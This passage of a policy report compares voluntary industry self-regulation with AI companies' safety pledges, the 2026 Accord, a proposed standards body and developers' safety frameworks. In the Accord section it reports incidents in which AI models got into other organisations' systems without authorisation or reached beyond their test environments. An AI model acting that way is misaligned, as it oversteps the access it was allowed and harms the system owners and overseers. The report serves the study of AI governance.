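Responsible Care made third-party certification mandatory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change, using 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) made a similar comparison for 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents.

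A small benefit could have escaped both studies, especially for accidents, which are rare. Still, the results are disappointing for anyone who expects audits alone to rescue a weak code. A certifier can confirm only that a company does what the code requires. If the code requires a procedure for reducing waste but no particular reduction, a plant can pass the audit and pollute as before. The same would be true of an AI audit that checked whether a developer had a process for assessing risk, without a standard for how much risk was acceptable. (Companies also usually choose and pay their certifiers, a problem that a later section takes up.)

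### Promises under a regulator's eye

Government inspections may do more than private certification. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to finding and correcting their own violations, and the study examined which of them followed through.

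Short and Toffel found that plants were more likely to keep the commitment if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were less likely to keep it, so self-regulation worked least well at the plants that most needed to improve. They also found that companies followed through more often when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions.

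Close inspection helped while explicit threats did not, possibly because inspection continues after the company signs and the threat has ended. This suggests that an AI developer's pledge made under government pressure is worth little unless the government keeps checking afterwards. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement. The plants they studied were also under a binding law throughout, so even the successes were not examples of self-regulation alone.

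### The nuclear operators' institute

The strongest example of successful self-regulation comes from nuclear power. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute inspects each plant with teams that include experienced staff from other operators, who can recognise a badly run control room. It reports each plant's rating to the industry's chief executives, so the head of a poorly run company has to face peers who know about it. The ratings also affect what an operator pays for insurance.

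The institute can also put pressure on operators through the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government agency that licenses reactors and can close them. King and Lenox report that the institute had twice given the commission its assessment of a plant. The commission then carried out its own inspections, and in one case it ordered the plant to shut down. An operator that ignores its peers therefore risks losing the income from a reactor.

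Joseph Rees, in a 1994 study that King and Lenox discuss, judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. He also noted that the nuclear industry had conditions the chemical industry lacked. It had fewer companies, and the commission was what he called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Government regulation also limited economic competition between the companies, so a utility that shared a safety lesson with another was not usually helping a rival take its customers.

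It is hard to know how much credit the institute deserves. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in concentrated industries almost every company tends to join such a programme at the same time, which leaves no outsiders to compare with the members. The commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. The system has missed serious problems too. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large cavity into the reactor vessel's lid. Neither the institute nor the commission had caught the corrosion in the years before.

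### A self-regulator with legal powers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the American brokers' self-regulator, can regulate an industry full of direct competitors because its powers rest on law. FINRA examines its members and can fine, suspend or expel them. Since membership is compulsory, an expelled firm can no longer do business. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA, approves its rules and can overturn its penalties.

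A self-regulator with legal powers may still fail to use them against its members. In 1996 the Securities and Exchange Commission censured FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, for failing to deal with a pricing practice that kept dealers' profits high at investors' expense. The commission made the association strengthen its enforcement. The episode counts against self-regulation by brokers, but it also illustrates the value of an agency that can discipline the self-regulator.

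### What separates success from failure

| | Responsible Care before 2005 | Nuclear operators' institute | FINRA | Planned AI body, as of late September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks members | The members themselves | Teams that include staff from other operators | FINRA's own examiners | Certified auditors; its own testing role is undecided |
| Harshest sanction | Expulsion, never used | Referral to a regulator that can close the plant | Expulsion from the business | Not announced |
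| Government behind it | None behind the code itself | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Securities and Exchange Commission | None planned |
| Can a company stay out? | Yes | In principle, but every US operator belongs | Not if it sells to the public | Probably |
| Competition between members | Strong | Limited | Strong | Very strong |

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need explicit sanctions administered by "informed outsiders", meaning people who can investigate a company and have no stake in protecting it. After 2005, Responsible Care's certification brought in outside inspectors but had no measurable effect, which suggests that the sanctions and the standard matter too. FINRA shows that a self-regulator can enforce its rules despite strong competition between companies if those companies cannot leave.

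These cases are few and differ in many ways. The nuclear industry had expert inspectors, shared insurance, a powerful regulator and little competition, so nobody can tell which of these it needed. The inequality in the previous section gives some reason to think that they work together, because inspectors raise the detection probability and a regulator or insurer raises the loss that follows detection.

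Industries also differ in what they are trying to protect. Fishermen who overfish lose their own catch, whereas chemical companies feared for a shared reputation. King and Lenox observe that a trade association can protect a reputation by changing public opinion without changing its members' behavior. Public alarm also prompted the recent interest in self-regulation among AI companies.

### The proposed standards body for AI

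In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published an essay proposing a US-led standards body modelled on FINRA. The essay prompted Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to discuss a body that would test advanced models before release (Rubio-Licht, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, 2026). OpenAI said publicly on 15 September that work on such a body was under way (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026).

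Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. In late September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without the government and hoped to launch the group by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The group's provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that it had launched.

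Li Jia gives the fullest description of the plan, in a Chinese-language article for the financial news site Wallstreetcn. The body would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, certify auditors and specify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. This goes further than the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' existing association, which identifies good practices, supports research and shares information. The working group had not decided whether the new body should run tests itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already tests some models, but some members of the group doubted that the center had enough resources for the job.

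So far, the plan copies FINRA's tasks but not the source of its power. Stan notes that the companies have not said how the body would enforce its standards. If expulsion were the harshest penalty, an expelled AI developer could still sell its models, whereas an expelled broker could not keep trading. Expulsion would matter more if insurers, large customers or government departments refused to deal with uncertified developers. The nuclear institute gets part of its influence this way, but nothing in the reported plan would create such pressure on AI developers.

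Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties organisation, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools." She wants developers to be required to fix the faults testers find, and wants it to be clear who is responsible for acting on failed tests. Her view agrees with the evidence from Responsible Care. A body that certifies auditors could make audits much better, but a developer would still be free to release a model that had failed one.

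Copying the nuclear institute's inspection system would be difficult too. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, has proposed that leading American and Chinese companies test each other's models before release. These testers would have the necessary expertise, but they could learn valuable secrets, and their employers would profit from any delay the inspection caused. Utilities had much less reason to abuse each other's trust because they had separate territories and regulated prices. A permanent staff with no ties to any particular developer would be safer, though more expensive to recruit.

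The small number of leading developers is an advantage, because a few companies can agree on rules more easily than 1,500 can, and each has a larger stake in the industry's reputation. However, Li reports that Meta and many developers of open-source models would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, though they could be included later if their models exceeded a capability threshold. The new body would set that threshold, so its founders would help decide which rivals must submit to their standards. Some people in the industry fear this would create a barrier to entry, particularly for open-source developers who had no say in the rules.

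The choice of leaders will also affect how independent the body is. Li lists several possible chief executives and chairs, including Condoleezza Rice, a former US secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, a science adviser to President Biden. One possible scientific adviser, Paul Christiano, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and also advises the Commerce Department's testing centre. Another, Beth Barnes, founded the evaluator METR. It is hard to find people with this kind of experience who have no ties to the industry or its evaluators. The working group had not approached everyone on the list, so the list is a better guide to the kind of body the companies have in mind than to who will run it.

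If the body failed as Responsible Care did, outsiders might never find out. King and Lenox could test whether Responsible Care worked only because the law had created a public record of chemical releases from both members and non-members. They warned that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no comparable public measure of how much risk each developer creates. Standard reports of safety incidents would be a start, if the body published them and outsiders could tell whether a company that reported few incidents had actually had few. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding a new institution, whether or not it solves the problem.

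### The antitrust obstacle

Antitrust law also limits how competitors can enforce safety rules on each other. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. King and Lenox cite antitrust rules as one reason the chemical association relied on gentle pressure. A safety motive is not a sufficient defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would endanger the public.

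The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. A common test method or a standard form for reporting incidents leaves each developer free to decide when to release a model. An agreement to withhold any model that fails a test restrains competition more directly, and a group that cuts off a rival for refusing may face a claim of organising a boycott. A joint limit on the speed of development would be riskier still, because it resembles an agreement to restrict output. Yet in Gan's model, described in the previous section, a common rule on speed reduces the danger far more than audits do, so the most useful agreement may be the hardest to defend in court.

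On 18 September 2026, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The plaintiffs may struggle, because similar public statements are not by themselves an agreement, and US law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation. Even so, the threat of a suit can discourage the private, detailed discussions that a standards body would need. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work need not wait for one.

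In November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published the views of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. One good reason to be wary of exemptions is that competitors allowed to coordinate on safety can also agree to do less of it. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of using their cooperation on pollution controls to delay the technology. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing.

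The government could issue guidance on which joint measures by AI companies it does not intend to challenge, but private plaintiffs, such as the chatbot subscribers, could still sue. FINRA faces less antitrust risk because Congress provided for self-regulation by brokers and a government agency approves the rules. A similar law for AI could reduce that risk and also supply the compulsory membership and penalties that the present plan lacks. It would require the federal involvement that the companies sought first and failed to get.

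## Have AI companies kept the promises they made to governments?

With no law to compel them, AI companies have mostly made promises to governments, including four general pledges on safety since July 2023. Under the first two, the large developers did much of what outsiders could easily see, but left little evidence of whether they did the rest. The other two are too recent to judge.

| Pledge | Companies | What outsiders can most easily check |
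|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 at first, 16 by July 2024 | Published reports on models, and rewards for finding faults |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 at first, later 20 | Whether a company published a safety framework by February 2025 |
| The Accord, September 2026 | 6 | Whether a company announces an auditor |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Participants from at least six large companies | Very little |

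### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first to sign the White House's pledge, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which contains eight commitments. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour, which is called red-teaming, and to have outside experts do the same. They promised to share information about risks with each other and with governments, guard the weights of unreleased models, and reward outsiders who reported faults. They also promised to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on their models, study harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

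Some of these commitments are specific enough to check. For instance, the companies agreed that red-teamers would give significant attention to whether a model can copy itself, and that only staff whose jobs required it would have access to the weights. Other commitments are hardly promises, such as the one in which companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". The companies also agreed to release weights only when they intended to. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* points out that this left open how they would decide whether to let the public download a model, a question on which Meta disagreed with most of the others.

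The commitments were also narrow in scope. Those that mentioned particular models covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company whose new model only matched the best one on the market could argue that it didn't have to report on it. When the second group of companies signed, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model. This closed that gap but still left out any model weaker than the company's best.

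Nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies complied. A year later, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies' safety work, told Transformer for its article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, though often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders for finding faults, but their programmes excluded jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. OpenAI's programme excluded all problems with its models. Stein-Perlman thought the commitment was worded so vaguely that even a programme with many such exclusions arguably complied.

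The companies had promised to give self-replication significant attention, and they had less room to claim that they had complied with this clause. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for self-replication, and a Meta spokesperson confirmed that the company ran no specific test. Meta argued that it tested for autonomous hacking ability, which could be a precursor. That is a reasonable argument about risk, but the promise was about self-replication itself.

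### What the scores measure

The fullest assessment comes from Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators and scored all 16 signatories on each, using material the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got one point if that material showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero if the evidence was insufficient or the researchers found none.

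The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, and Apple came last with 13%. Scores differed widely between indicators, some of which appear below. The last column is a judgement about the promise and is not part of the study.

| Part of the pledge | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 | Could a company comply without publishing anything? |
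|---|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 | No |
| Report what the model should not be used for | 15 | No |
| Share information with other companies | 9 | Yes |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 | Yes |
| Red-team for every risk area in the pledge | 2 | Partly, since companies also promised to disclose their procedures |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 | Yes |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 | Yes |
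| Help citizens understand AI | 0 | Hardly |

Companies did best on promises to publish information. This could mean that they neglect promises outsiders can't check, or that they kept those promises in ways the study couldn't detect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have kept a promise without publishing proof, and say that the companies had not agreed to publish any apart from public reporting.

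How much we can infer from a zero therefore depends on the promise. Companies averaged only 17% on the security of model weights, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. But companies have good reason not to describe their defences to thieves, and some of the signatories largely don't develop models. Meta, one of the 11, was giving away the weights of its leading models at the time, so it had less to protect after releasing them. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three available points, so a company can evidently disclose something about its security without revealing the details.

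A company that offers rewards for finding faults has every reason to advertise them, because a secret reward attracts nobody. Eight companies scored zero on this commitment, and the average score was 34%. Those zeros are much better evidence of a broken promise than the zeros on weight security.

The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against those steps. Meta earned the child-protection point for partnering with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. The average score for marking AI-generated content was 92%, partly because companies that made no audio or image models received full marks. The average among the eight companies that made such models was 84%.

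Published material can't reveal a test a company ran badly. OpenAI received full points for red-teaming, yet Transformer cites a Washington Post report that the company rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o into a week, and that staff planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to launch. Wang and colleagues excluded leaks and press reports so that every company would control its own score. This was fair to the companies, but it meant a whistleblower's account could not lower a score.

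The pledge was vague, which made scoring harder. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76% of them, compared with the 50% expected if they had tossed coins. The whole team then discussed the disagreements and settled on final scores. Because the scores involved this much judgment, a gap of a few points between two companies means little, but the gap between OpenAI and Apple is large enough to matter.

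It is also hard to say whether the pledge changed anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74%. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that joined in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories' business already fitted the commitments better. If so, their higher scores partly reflect what they would have done anyway. Researchers had the same difficulty with Responsible Care. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report after six months on what they did for each commitment, partly to show what had changed.

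### Asking the companies directly

In February 2024, at a security conference in Munich, 27 AI companies and social media platforms signed a narrower pledge, an accord against deceptive AI content in elections. It had eight commitments, including one to be open with the public about their efforts. A year later, the results were reviewed in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) by the Brennan Center, a policy institute that works on voting and democracy. Signatories had been asked three times to report on their progress, so the centre did not have to rely on what companies chose to publish.

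About 85% of the companies gave some information to Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee. Fewer than half sent an update to the accord's own website, and only 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center. The most likely explanation is that companies found a powerful senator harder to ignore than a nonprofit, though they may have been tired of the question by the time the Brennan Center asked.

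Even the replies to Warner covered only 75% of the commitments on average, and many contained little that anyone could check. The social network X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but did not describe what those teams did. Google gave much more detail, including a €25 million contribution to a fund for fact-checkers.

The review has the same weakness as the White House scores, though milder. The Brennan Center rated each company on its best answer to each commitment and accepted every claim without verifying it. Asking companies directly can bring out facts they would not otherwise have published, but a company that has broken its promise can still give a confident answer. The outcome of the elections is also little help in judging whether the companies kept their promises. The centre knew of no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation had changed the result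 of a major election, but that could be because the companies worked hard or because the threat was smaller than people feared.

The centre concluded that voluntary commitments can encourage good practice but can't replace enforceable regulation. It also suggested improvements to any future accord, such as having signatories pay into a common fund for independent audits and having outside experts supervise the auditors.

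### Seoul and the late safety reports

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 improved on the White House pledge by setting a deadline. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next international AI summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set out the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risk below that level.

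Anyone could check whether a framework existed. By METR's count, 12 of the 20 companies had published one by March 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had done so before or around the time of the Seoul summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the days before the Paris summit or as it opened, which suggests that the date made a difference. Mistral AI of France and Zhipu AI of China were among those that had published nothing METR counted. Elon Musk's xAI met the deadline with a document marked as a draft, promised a revision within three months, and took until August. No penalty followed for anyone. (Whether the frameworks bind the companies that wrote them is the subject of the next section.)

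The companies also promised to be open about how they carried out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) quotes a passage under which they should still share more detailed information with trusted actors such as their home governments. An outsider who finds a gap in a report therefore can't tell whether the company withheld the information from everyone or gave it to officials privately.

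In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card, its version of a system card. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* contrasts the release with Google's promise to the White House to report publicly on its models. Google said that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. But within days it had made the experimental version available to free users of its Gemini app.

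Google published a short model card on 16 April, about three weeks after the release, and a fuller report at the end of the month. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said that it was meeting the commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

Google has a fair case if the commitments are read strictly. The White House text called for a report on each significant new release but set no deadline, and the Seoul commitments did not require a card for each model. A late report also doesn't show that the tests were late. But a report is most useful before millions of people have the model, when a bad result could still delay the release. Google's critics were right that publishing the report late defeated much of its purpose.

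In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its model card in August. In these cases the company that had made the promise also decided whether a release was "experimental" or a model was "frontier", and therefore whether the promise applied.

### The Accord of September 2026

The Accord is a two-page document with four layers of control, similar to those banks use. As Mascellino describes them, the first is a set of internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use. The second is an internal team that checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems. The third is an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment. The fourth is an independent board committee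 that oversees the whole system and receives reports from the people running the controls, the internal team, and the external auditor or evaluator.

The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both had joined the White House and Seoul pledges. No Chinese developer signed either.

The Accord gives outsiders less than the 2023 pledge did in one way, because its four layers send reports to a committee of the company's own directors, while the 2023 signatories promised reports to the public. Even if the committee did its job perfectly, a researcher using Wang and colleagues' method might have almost nothing to score.

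Under one term, companies should ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. This term is easier for outsiders to test because the owner of a hacked system may notice. It followed a series of such incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

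The agreement carries no penalties. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a means of enforcing it. Developers may still face some legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. It could, for example, act against a developer that advertised an independent audit it had never commissioned. Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would catch wrongdoers, but a few days later he chose its chairman and the director of national intelligence to lead an AI task force, according to Ruberry (2026) in *Trump unveils AI task force*. The task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force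 starts work with a 120-day clock*. It is not clear what the government would do to a company that ignored the warning.

The Accord originally had no dates. On 3 December 2026 the six companies and the task force agreed on some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models |
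| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Make public a roadmap, with dates, for its technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Bring minimum internal standards for the controls into force |
| End of January 2027 | Aim to convene an independent committee of the board, which would review compliance |

The dates make the Accord easier to check, as the Paris deadline did for the Seoul commitments. By the new year it should be fairly clear whether each company has announced a team, an auditor and a roadmap. But a company could do all of that without making any model safer. No date requires the auditor to finish its work, and none of the five items involves publishing what the auditor finds. The minimum standards are internal, so a company could set itself a low bar and clear it. For the board committee, the companies have only agreed to "aim" to hold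 a meeting. (The independence of the auditors, whom the companies will hire themselves, is a separate problem that a later section discusses.)

The Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) called the Accord nonbinding. LaCasse (2026), in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, cites the same report but calls the deadlines binding, and adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. For a company deciding whether to comply, those consequences matter more than whether the deadlines are called binding.

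### Supporters and critics of the Accord

Trump argued for the Accord partly on practical grounds, telling reporters that frontier models are so complex that outsiders would find them very hard to examine. He also praised the companies' self-policing so far. The difficulty is real, and it is an equally good argument for caution because it also makes the self-policing hard to judge.

The companies' leaders supported the agreement to different degrees. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said there was no conflict between innovation and safety. According to Duball, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the agreement a start and "not the only thing we will ever do". Dario Amodei of Anthropic was more guarded, saying that AI carried very real risks and that ways of addressing them were still under discussion. The Accord acknowledges that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

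In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally opposes regulation, welcomed the Accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation. He considered it a positive step in many ways but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, rejected the whole approach. He told NPR that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the harm to Americans. He expects competing developers to keep making unsafe decisions as long as the public bears the consequences. In a related result, Gan's model, described earlier, predicts that the Accord's audits would lower the danger without slowing the companies down.

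Duball, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, presents the Accord as a stopgap while Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress remains deadlocked. He also gives an example of how lapses tend to come to light. On the day the Accord was signed, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before a breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The newspaper had seen company emails in which executives pressed for faster testing. The public had not learned of the staff's warnings through either the White House or the Seoul commitments.

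The Hugging Face breach also led to a class action against OpenAI in California. The plaintiffs rely on ordinary law, so they don't have to show that the company broke a voluntary commitment. If they win, the case could cost OpenAI more than any broken pledge has cost an AI company so far.

### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest and vaguest document is a set of ten principles, which are not strictly a promise to a government. King Charles met AI leaders, including Huang and Demis Hassabis, at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, which hosts private discussions on international affairs, then developed the principles in confidential talks and published them on 4 December.

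The 10 principles from King Charles's AI summit call for AI that is safe, honest and transparent by design, for caution at the frontier, and for humans to remain accountable where the stakes are highest, according to The Next Web's summary (*King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, 2026). Others concern fair sharing of the benefits, more fulfilling work and wider access to education.

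It isn't obvious which companies have committed to the Dumfries House Principles on AI, or what they have promised. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories and says it is unclear whether the principles bind them. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) describes people from these companies and Amazon as participants who contributed to the text. It adds that the principles are meant to offer values and limits for judging choices, not to prescribe a regulatory system.

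An outsider would struggle to show that a company had broken a principle of this kind, because almost any developer can argue that it was cautious, and a company that only took part in the discussion can deny having promised anything. The principles could still be useful if a later agreement turned them into duties. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed them but said engineers now had to put them into practice by making clear who is accountable at each stage of a system's life and by testing and monitoring systems as they change.

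## Do companies' own safety frameworks bind them?

A safety framework can push a company to build safeguards it would otherwise put off, but it is binding only until the company rewrites it. The frameworks that developers promised at Seoul are more specific than any of their pledges to governments, and some have changed what companies did. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones.

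### How a framework works

Most frameworks consist of if-then rules with four parts: a capability threshold, a test for it, a safeguard that the company must have once a model crosses it, and a promise to hold back if the safeguard is missing. For example, the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in May 2025 set one threshold at the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic would test its more capable models for this ability, using versions without the safety training that might hide it.

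If Anthropic could not show that a model fell well short of the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. The model then needed filters that held up against persistent misuse, and security that would stop most people from stealing the weights. If these weren't ready, Anthropic promised to use stopgaps that gave the same assurance or, failing that, to withdraw the model. It also promised to pause training on any equally capable model until the security was in place.

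Under such a rule, managers set the conditions for a launch before they know what a delay would cost. Safety staff can then point to a written requirement instead of arguing for each safeguard.

### One threshold, step by step

Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest on 2 December. One threshold in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns AI that automates AI research, which could make every other danger arrive sooner.

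Anthropic counts this threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts the threshold as crossed if AI progress reaches double its normal rate, automation is a plausible cause, and further acceleration looks likely. If effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) normally grows 9-fold in a year, doubling the rate means it grows about 81-fold in a year.

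The table shows the steps a model goes through under the policy. The Trust is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside Anthropic's management that helps choose the company's directors.

| Decision | What the policy provides | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| How to word the threshold | Management proposes changes and the board approves them | **Company alone**, after consulting the Trust |
| Whether a model has crossed it | Anthropic weighs its own tests and its own estimate of normal progress | **Company alone** |
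| Which safeguards to build | Anthropic plans security research, logs of all critical development work and tests of the model's behaviour | **Company alone** |
| Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, make the final decision | **Company alone**, unless the case leans heavily on rivals being as dangerous; then the Trust must also approve |
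| Whether outsiders review the case | Anthropic must commission a review if it has cut important material from the public report | Company or Trust; the Trust also approves the reviewers |
| Whether to hold back | Anthropic promises to delay only in certain competitive situations | **Company alone** |

Outside reviewers can publish criticisms but can't stop a release. Anthropic's policy also lists much stronger protections for a model this capable, including security against well-resourced states and the company's own chief executive, but these are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally.

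Anthropic promises to delay a model past this threshold in only two cases. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay for as long as it keeps a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case for their safety, it will delay until its own protections match theirs. It makes no promise to wait if rivals are close behind and their safeguards are doubtful, which seems the most likely situation, though it says it would strongly consider waiting. Anthropic acknowledges that it may often lack the evidence that would trigger a delay, because companies can't see much of each other's internal models or safeguards.

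### How outsiders grade the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers, from the French nonprofit SaferAI, published the quotations behind each score. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%.

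| Part of the framework | Median score | Best practice found anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The right-hand column shows what a company would score if it matched its peers' strongest practice on every criterion. Scores are low partly because the field is young, while aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. That is a weaker excuse for low governance scores, because a company can appoint a risk officer or involve its internal auditors without new science. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

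The most serious finding is that most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps, including a pause in development. A company that says it may consider a pause has kept its word whether or not it pauses. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its thresholds relied on words like "severe" with no way to measure them. Stelling and colleagues conclude that such vagueness makes it hard to predict what a company will do, or to tell afterwards whether it kept a commitment. They graded documents, though, and a company with a weak document could still be careful in practice.

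The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, but it leaves the grading to outside experts. For the July 2026 edition, they graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators based on public material and a survey of the companies. Grades range from F (0 points) to A+ (4.3 points).

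| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

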